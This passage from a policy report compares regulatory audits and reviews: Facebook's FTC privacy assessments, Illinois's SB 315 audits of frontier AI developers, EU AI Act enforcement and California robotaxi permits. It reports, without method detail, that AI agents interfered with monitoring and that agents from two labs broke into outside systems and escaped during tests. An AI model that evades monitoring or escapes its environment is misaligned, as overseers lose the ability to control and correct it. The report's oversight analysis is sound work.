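Bonta's complaint also draws on those efforts, citing OpenAI's own reports on how its agents interfered with monitoring and how more capable models become harder to supervise, while accusing the company of a lack of transparency. This could discourage candour because, as Figueroa and colleagues' model of regulation suggests, a company has little reason to look for evidence that can only be used against it. OpenAI's lawyers may now want more say over what Apollo and the others publish. But a company that publishes nothing would find it harder to show a court that it had taken the problem seriously.

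A court order would bind OpenAI whether or not it agreed, and a judge would need a way to check that the company was obeying. Outside assessors could do this, and their findings would then carry legal weight that they lack under the agreements OpenAI signed in November.

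## Facebook's two-yearly privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy controls every two years for twenty years. The assessments cover privacy, not AI safety, so they don't show how well an outsider could judge a dangerous model. But they provide more than a decade of evidence about what a company is allowed to keep doing after it passes or fails a review ordered by a regulator.

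### The 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their information. It alleged, for example, that an app as simple as a television quiz could often read a user's relationship status and find every photo the user had uploaded. Facebook denied the allegations but agreed to settle.

The resulting order, published in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions, Volume 154* (2012), banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required Facebook to get a user's clear consent before sharing information more widely than that user's settings allowed, and to run a privacy programme that identified and controlled foreseeable risks.

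The outside assessments covered this programme. Facebook chose and hired the assessor, though an FTC official had to approve the choice. The first assessment dealt with 180 days and each later one with two years. The assessor had to:

1. list the privacy controls Facebook had used
2. explain why they suited the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data
3. explain how they met the order's requirements
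4. certify that they had worked well enough throughout the period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy

Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC but could keep later ones until the FTC asked for them.

The order did not say what would happen if the assessor refused to certify the controls. The FTC could seek up to $16,000 a day for each violation of the order, and a failed assessment might have helped prove one. At that rate, a single violation lasting a full two-year assessment period would have cost Facebook about $11.7 million, although the FTC could allege many violations at once. Meanwhile, Facebook could keep running its products and launching new ones.

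### What the FTC turned down

The FTC's *Letters to Commenters* (2012) show that many people who commented on the draft order wanted something stricter. One asked for random, unannounced audits. The FTC replied that the two-yearly assessments would be an important way to monitor Facebook, and that it could seek penalties without waiting for the next assessment.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted to stop Facebook from creating facial recognition profiles without users' consent. The FTC answered that the privacy programme would have to protect biometric data and that the assessments would help ensure it did. EPIC also wanted the FTC to publish the assessments as fully as the law allowed. The FTC said people could request them under freedom of information law, but it might have to withhold trade secrets.

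Chris Hoofnagle, of Berkeley's law school, objected that Facebook would keep its profits from a "clearly unfair" practice. He wanted the company to give up the money and restore the privacy settings users had when they joined. The FTC replied that it had to consider the time and expense of litigation, and hoped the threat of penalties would deter Facebook. It thought restoring the old settings would confuse people.

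The FTC then issued the order without changing it.

### How PwC assessed Facebook

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2013) said the first assessment involved fifteen weeks of work at its headquarters and more than 65 in-person meetings. It added that the report identified areas where controls could improve.

In 2018 the FTC released to EPIC a copy of PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018), which covers February 2015 to February 2017. The assessment had three main steps:

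1. Facebook's managers described the privacy programme in a statement called Management's Assertion.
2. PwC tested the controls by asking questions, observing procedures and inspecting evidence.
3. PwC gave its opinion on whether the controls had worked well enough.

Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC's opinion, which was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC tested whether the controls worked, but the managers under assessment had written the description of the programme. If they left out a risk, PwC could check every listed control and still miss it.

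The order permitted this method because it required only procedures that the profession generally accepted. The method is less risky in financial accounting because outside standards determine what managers must include in their accounts. Facebook had much more freedom to decide what a good privacy programme looked like. The FTC had often called the assessments "audits" in its letters to the public, which may have led people to expect a more independent search for problems.

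The scope of the assessments was also open to dispute. The FTC asked how PwC had dealt with companies that Facebook bought during an assessment period. Facebook (2018) explained the process in a reply that the FTC later released, but argued that the order limited what an assessment had to cover.

### A pass during the Cambridge Analytica affair

PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough from February 2015 to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance of privacy. 9to5Mac dates PwC's report to 12 April 2017, the last day the order allowed.

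A year later, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political data consultancy, had improperly obtained the personal data of Facebook users, millions of them according to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC* (2018), a Reuters story. Facebook had found out in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK* (2018). It therefore knew about this for more than half of the period that PwC's favorable assessment covered.

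*Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (Associated Press, 2018) reports that it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the leaks. Either the assessment depended on Facebook to volunteer its own failures, or PwC knew about the leaks and decided that they were compatible with a pass. PwC declined to comment.

The order did not require Facebook to tell the assessor about particular incidents. Facebook did have to keep its own documents that cast doubt on its compliance and show them to the FTC on request, but the FTC would have needed some reason to ask.

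One serious incident does not prove that PwC's opinion was wrong, because reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. The FTC's later case against Facebook is stronger evidence that the opinion was wrong. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the government alleged in 2019 that Facebook had failed to establish and maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to deal with the risks. PwC had certified much the same programme two years earlier. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the government or PwC was right.

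The assessments do not seem to have prompted any earlier action either. The FTC's public timeline of the case, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists nothing between August 2012 and July 2019, although PwC completed at least three assessments in those years.

### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, a penalty that the FTC (2019) called unprecedented. The settlement also changed the rules for assessments. A new order took effect in April 2020, after a federal court approved the settlement.

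| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses and the FTC approves | The same, but the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Evidence | Procedures that the profession generally accepts | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing; it may not rely primarily on managers' statements |
| Frequency | After 180 days, then every two years for twenty years | The same, plus a report to a board committee every quarter |
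| Who gets the report | The FTC, but after the first report only on request | The FTC, the Justice Department and the board committee |
| Privacy incidents | No duty to tell the assessor | Facebook must send the assessor and the FTC details of incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days of discovery |

The last row addresses the gap that Cambridge Analytica exposed. The new committee consists of directors who are not Facebook executives. JD Supra's *FTC Unfriends Facebook* reports that managers may not attend the committee's meetings with the assessor, so the assessor can criticise them more freely. But Facebook still chooses the assessor, even though experiments in other industries suggest that auditors report more accurately when the company they audit does not choose them.

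The settlement also requires Facebook to carry out its own privacy review of every new or modified product before release (Hunton, *Update FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*). Mark Zuckerberg must certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and could face criminal penalties for a false certification (FTC, 2019).

Three of the five commissioners voted for the settlement and two dissented. The majority argue in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the settlement went far beyond what the FTC could have expected to win after years in court.

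### A tougher assessor

The next assessor was Protiviti, a consultancy, whose first report covered the programme's first six months. The report stated that Protiviti "did not primarily rely on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses but also concluded that Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement. A letter from the campaign group Fairplay quotes Protiviti as writing that the programme needed "substantial additional work".

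Facebook accepted that it had more to do. Its chief privacy officer for products claimed in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) that the agreement with the FTC had already improved almost every part of the company's approach to privacy.

The new rules on evidence may explain why Protiviti was more critical than PwC. But the 2020 order also required a much more ambitious programme, and Protiviti examined it when it was only six months old, so PwC might have found gaps in it too.

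### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to explain why it should not face tighter restrictions. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) gives the grounds as Meta's record of alleged violations and the assessor's findings that Meta had not complied with its privacy programme. The alleged violations included breaches of children's privacy law, so the assessor's findings were only part of the case.

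The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from young users' data and to restrict its use of facial recognition. It also proposed a new power for the assessor, under which Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses.

This last rule would have changed the assessments from monitoring to authorisation. Meta may launch products under the existing order even if the assessor finds problems, but the proposal would require a clean report first, so an assessor who reached no conclusion would delay the launch. The law firm Kelley Drye objects in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

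The rule might also have made assessors more reluctant to report problems. Any company of Meta's size will have some gaps in its privacy controls. An assessor who knew that one material gap could hold up launches across several apps would be under heavy pressure to call it immaterial, especially if Meta had chosen the assessor.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Protiviti's findings justified such a severe response. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) notes that the FTC blacked out so much of its public order that readers could not tell which gaps the assessor had found. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that the FTC was relying on the first report, from 2021, when a newer one was probably due that summer. The 2021 report could still be good evidence that Meta had broken the order that year, but it was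 weaker evidence that Meta needed new restrictions in 2023.

### Three years of argument

Meta disputed the allegations and the FTC's right to change the order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the proceeding. In November 2024 a lawyer for Meta told the commissioners that they could not make large changes without the company's consent, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Pushes Back Against FTC Effort to Toughen Privacy Order* (2024).

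The FTC rejected that argument in January 2025 in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who was about to become chair, agreed that the FTC had the authority to modify the settlement. But Swift (2025) warned in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement* that any sanctions could still be years away.

The dispute continued in autumn 2026, when, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports, a lawyer for Meta told a federal court that it, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The restrictions proposed in 2023 had apparently not taken effect. Protiviti's findings had helped the FTC argue for a smaller mandate for Meta, but more than five years after the period they covered, they had not reduced it.

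State governments achieved more by suing. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay 29 states about $12.2 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of its platforms to two hours a day by default. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) adds that Meta and a committee of the states will jointly select an auditor, who will publish summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting serious failures. The states therefore have more say over the choice of reviewer than the FTC has. But the settlement itself sets the limits on teenagers' use, and the auditor will only check that Meta carries them out.

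### Did passing give Facebook more freedom?

Facebook never needed to pass a privacy assessment to launch a product or collect more data, so passing did not legally widen what it could do. The pass in 2017 left its mandate unchanged, and a fail would also have changed nothing until the FTC took further action.

A favourable report could still have given Facebook more freedom in practice if it made the FTC less likely to investigate. The FTC took no public action for seven years. That may have been because of the reports or, more simply, because it had not found a violation it thought worth pursuing. Its public documents don't show that it held back because of PwC's opinions.

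The assessments may have had a greater effect before PwC began work. When the FTC refused to require unannounced audits or consent for facial recognition profiles, it cited the planned assessments as a safeguard. If it would otherwise have imposed those rules, the promise of outside review left Facebook with a wider mandate. But the FTC had already negotiated the settlement and rejected other demands unrelated to assessments, so it might have refused anyway. It did not propose the new restrictions on facial recognition until eleven years later.

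## Audits and reviews set by law in Illinois and the European Union

The FTC ordered assessments of Facebook after accusing it of misleading users. Illinois will require a yearly audit of every large developer of advanced AI, even if no one has accused it of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), has been able to restrict the sale of an AI model, but the EU does not require a yearly audit.

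### Who needs an audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires audits. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York first passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

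The audits apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 315 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover a model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice.

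From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it approaches ten topics. These include when it considers a model's abilities dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

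The yearly audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

### What the auditor does

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries for the state agency and a ban on misleading statements about risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the Act in general, but the Act's text limits the audit to Section 10. The duty to report serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

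The auditor's report must:

- say whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements
- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the rules
- describe the auditor's methods and evidence, and disclose any conflicts of interest

SB 315 does not define "substantially" or "material", so an auditor has a lot of room to treat a lapse as minor.

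Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and the state has no say, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Facebook, by contrast, needed the FTC's approval for its assessor.

The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few organisations will qualify at first. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. SB 315 does not specify, for example, whether METR's free use of developers' models would count as a financial interest.

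The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including complete versions of anything it published with cuts. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or making copies. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the auditor to recheck something later. SB 315 does not mention interviews with staff, which the critics of OpenAI's programme considered essential.

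Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may know no more about the audit than the public does.

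### The developer writes much of the test

SB 315 requires a developer to set thresholds for dangerous abilities but does not say where they should be. An auditor can object if the framework leaves out one of the ten topics. If the framework covers them all but sets a threshold far too high, the developer can still comply. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the audit is mainly a compliance review, with very little review of adequacy.

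SB 315 makes the promises in a developer's framework enforceable, because breaking them violates the law. If a company puts a promise like Anthropic's old stop rule in its Illinois framework and breaks it, the state can fine the company. Looser goals, like those in Anthropic's current policy, would be much harder to enforce, so the law may encourage developers to promise less.

A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one. A company that expects to break one of its own rules could therefore relax the rule first, and the auditor would have no deviation to report. The publication requirement still deters this somewhat, since journalists and rivals would notice a suspiciously timed change.

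### From a bad audit to a fine

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion has promised in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before using it widely inside the company. In March 2028 it gives a new model to all its engineers, but it finishes the tests six weeks later. The auditor discovers this. The following would then happen:

1. The auditor decides whether the lapse is material. If it is, the report must describe it, give the company's explanation and recommend any improvements.
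2. The developer publishes the summary and the redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state agency and the Attorney General.
3. The Attorney General may sue but does not have to. Nobody else can sue under this law.
4. In court, the Attorney General has to show that the developer broke its framework. The audit report could be evidence of this, but a bad report is not itself a violation.
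5. If the state wins, the developer pays up to $1 million for a first violation, depending on its severity, and up to $3 million for each later one.

The developer in this example takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Its engineers can keep using the model throughout the case, because SB 315 does not allow the auditor, the agency or the Attorney General to stop training or release based on a finding.

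From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is the only condition for operating. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and failing an audit does not invalidate it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the penalty for operating without a statement at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

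A developer that refuses an audit faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks its framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so paying the fine could be cheaper in the first year. The fine for a repeat violation makes refusal less attractive, and few companies would want to explain it to their customers.

A bad audit could harm a developer more through other legal proceedings than under SB 315 itself, which leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit findings may become evidence in other investigations and lawsuits, and could give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's weaknesses. If a model later caused harm, the victims could use an earlier audit to argue that the developer had known about the problem. California is already using OpenAI's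 own reports against it in this way, and is asking for court-ordered changes that SB 315 does not provide for.

A clean audit gives the developer no legal presumption or immunity, and the developer does not need one to release anything. It might help a company defend itself against a claim that it misled the public, because SB 315 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Cooley also expects audits to increase confidence among regulators, customers and investors. But under SB 315 itself, the developer's scope is the same whether it passes an audit, fails one or has none, so the audit has no direct effect on its mandate.

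### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that clear expectations about safety, transparency and accountability matter more as AI becomes more capable, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI lab to support the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state governments, said it would help set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet."

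Both companies also had self-interested reasons. They already publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the law costs them less than it costs a rival that does neither. The industry also wanted uniform rules. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lobbyists urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard by following the California and New York laws. SB 315 also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models themselves.

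Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed the bill. Megan Stokes of another trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objects to separate state AI laws in general. She says in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting laws create high costs that will hurt startups and American competitiveness. Her point about startups applies poorly to the audits, which are required only for companies with revenue above $500 million. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration also strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

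### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("Europe's AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") lists the main ones. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model under an open licence.

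The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of models with systemic risk to:

- write a safety framework and assess at least once a year whether it is still adequate and whether they are following it
- give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable
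- update the report if that explanation no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies
- have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none
- go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable

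The last of these is close to Anthropic's old stop rule. But the developer decides what counts as acceptable, just as developers in Illinois set their own criteria. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could also matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

The Commission treats outside evaluation as compulsory for the most capable models. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it an obligation under the AI Act. The Act's list of duties for these models requires evaluation but does not say outsiders must do it, so the requirement comes mainly from the code. A company that refused to hire outsiders might therefore argue that it had met the law in another way.

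Signing the code is voluntary. According to Arab 48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, though it is still subject to the AI Act. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signing the code of practice gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which probably makes dealing with the AI Office easier. It does not create a formal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow official European standards. General-purpose models need no permit to enter the European market, so a favourable outside evaluation does not give a company access to it.

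### The power to take a model off the market

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It would normally start by asking for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

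The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the Illinois example, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation. A developer can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

| | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Yearly audit from 2028 | Under the code: a yearly check of the framework, and model reports updated at least every six months for the most capable models |
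| Who reviews | An auditor the developer chooses | The developer, evaluators it chooses and, if the Commission decides, the AI Office or its experts |
| Main test | The developer's own framework and the duty to publish | The AI Act's duties, which the code spells out |
| Can a finding stop sales? | No | Yes, if the Commission decides to act |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
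| Legal benefit of a good result | None | No permit or immunity, but evidence of compliance |

The European system therefore monitors developers rather than authorising them, and a review can shrink a developer's mandate but not widen it. Unlike Illinois, the EU does not have to rely on a reviewer chosen by the developer, but it does have to find staff for the work. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission.

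### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some of the questions were about copyright and training data, and others about safety and security.

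Nemko Digital reports that the Commission also asked what access developers give external evaluators and how they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations. This could give outside reviews more influence than they have under the developers' own policies. When METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, Anthropic did not have to explain itself to anyone with legal power over it. If the AI Office keeps asking these questions, a developer that ignores its reviewers will have to explain why to a regulator that can restrict its sales.

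The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On 6 November it sent them more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

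The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. It had not yet fined either company or restricted any of their models.

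The Commission may not be able to punish the companies for these incidents, because the AI Act contains exemptions for research and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing the models as well as selling them. If the exemptions apply, the EU's strongest powers will not cover some of the companies' most dangerous work.

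Politics may also hold the Commission back. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and restricting a leading American model would be far more provocative than asking its developer questions.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic a second time because of the incidents, not because of a scheduled report or an outside evaluation. The routine reviews may still matter in the proceedings, since a company could cite a good evaluation to show that it had taken the risks seriously, and the Commission could use any warning the company ignored as evidence against it.

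### Proposals that would reward a pass

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would give developers a stronger reason to want a review. Under the original version, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give the developer some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Applying would be voluntary. A developer that failed would lose nothing except perhaps some reputation, while one that passed could release its model with less risk. The review would therefore tend to lead developers to do more of what the law already allowed. Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, since a certificate would be worth a lot of money.

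AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. This could make a good audit more believable, but the bill offers developers no reward for receiving one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which does not shield developers from liability for disasters, but they disagreed over a separate Illinois bill that would. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing that bill, SB 3444, under which developers would not be liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic opposed it, and Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

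In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Developers can release a model without undergoing the review. The testing framework is unpublished, so it is unclear whether a good result would help a company win government contracts or defend itself in court.

Taking part in voluntary testing before release would not excuse a developer from the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets companies follow equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules cover incident reporting and require independent audits that are about as strict as those in Illinois, or stricter. A voluntary test of one model does not meet that standard, and neither does the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

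Congress could still cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Under her version, the Illinois audits would probably survive if the federal requirements were weaker.

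## Robotaxi permits in California

A company needs permits from two state agencies to charge for driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry the public and charge fares. By contrast, a developer needs no permit to release a general-purpose AI model in Illinois or the EU.

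A favourable safety review can let a robotaxi company do something that was previously illegal. But officials carry out the reviews, relying mostly on evidence from the companies, so California's experience is a better guide to regulators than to independent auditors.

### The permit stages

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024) explains which permits a company needs:

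| What the company wants to do | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | Testing | None |
| Test without one | Driverless testing | None |
| Carry the public free, with a safety driver | Testing | Drivered pilot |
| Carry the public free, without one | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot |
| Charge fares, with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment |
| Charge fares, without one | Deployment | Driverless deployment |

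A company must operate for at least 30 days under the matching DMV permit before it can get a CPUC permit. For driverless rides, it must also submit a plan for keeping passengers safe. If it wants to charge for those rides, the commissioners themselves vote on the application.

California's DMV tightened its requirements in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy driverless cars commercially. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough for their intended use.

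A deployment permit covers only the conditions the California DMV has approved. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply again before it moves into a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours, adds a car model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It needs an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. The CPUC then reviews the effect on passengers.

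### What companies report and who checks it

A company with a deployment permit must regularly send the agencies data:

- **Every quarter, to the DMV:** miles driven, failures of the driving system, and each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to move it.
- **Every quarter, to the CPUC:** data on individual trips and on the service as a whole.
- **After a crash, to the DMV:** the full report that federal rules require.
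- **After a traffic violation, to the DMV:** any notice from a police officer, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. This rule took effect in July 2026.

DMV staff review the safety case. They may consult outside experts but don't have to. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, which discourages lying but doesn't help officials find honest mistakes.

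The mileage requirement is a weak test. If a car drives *n* miles without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile at 95% confidence, because a car with that rate would have a 5% chance (e^−3) of driving that far without one. For 50,000 miles, that is 60 crashes per million miles. The rules don't even require the miles to be crash-free. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drives 50,000 miles in well under a day, so the requirement mainly keeps out inexperienced companies. The DMV has to base most of its decision on the safety case and its own judgement.

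The deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Testing permits expire after two years, according to the California DMV, and CPUC permits expire after three. The most thorough reviews therefore happen when a company wants to expand.

The DMV's rules sometimes require it to expand what a company may do, but never to reduce it. The DMV must approve a complete application once testing has satisfied it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", and it must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem. After a bad finding, it can choose whether to restrict or suspend the permit, and no particular crash rate obliges it to act.

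### Cruise gets the whole city

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was the first company to get driverless permits from the CPUC. According to a CPUC document, it received its permit for free rides in June 2021 and its permit for paid rides in June 2022. At first, it could charge only at night and only in part of San Francisco.

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. (The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists the decision.) The city had objected, and its transport agencies wanted a more gradual expansion. Its fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in the way of its crews 55 times that year. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers.

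The division of work between the agencies may have made the city's objections easier to dismiss. The DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely, while the CPUC concentrates on the passenger service, and a robotaxi can block a fire engine without endangering its passenger.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was answering an emergency call. The DMV investigated and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, and Cruise agreed.

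Data filed with the agencies also gave some reason for caution. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used such data to compare crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had a much higher rate than human drivers, on both free and paid rides, while Waymo's had a lower one. The samples were small, with about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo, and a crash rate doesn't show who was at fault. But if officials had made the same comparison in 2023, they might have had grounds to restrict Cruise before anyone was badly hurt.

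### The crash and the video

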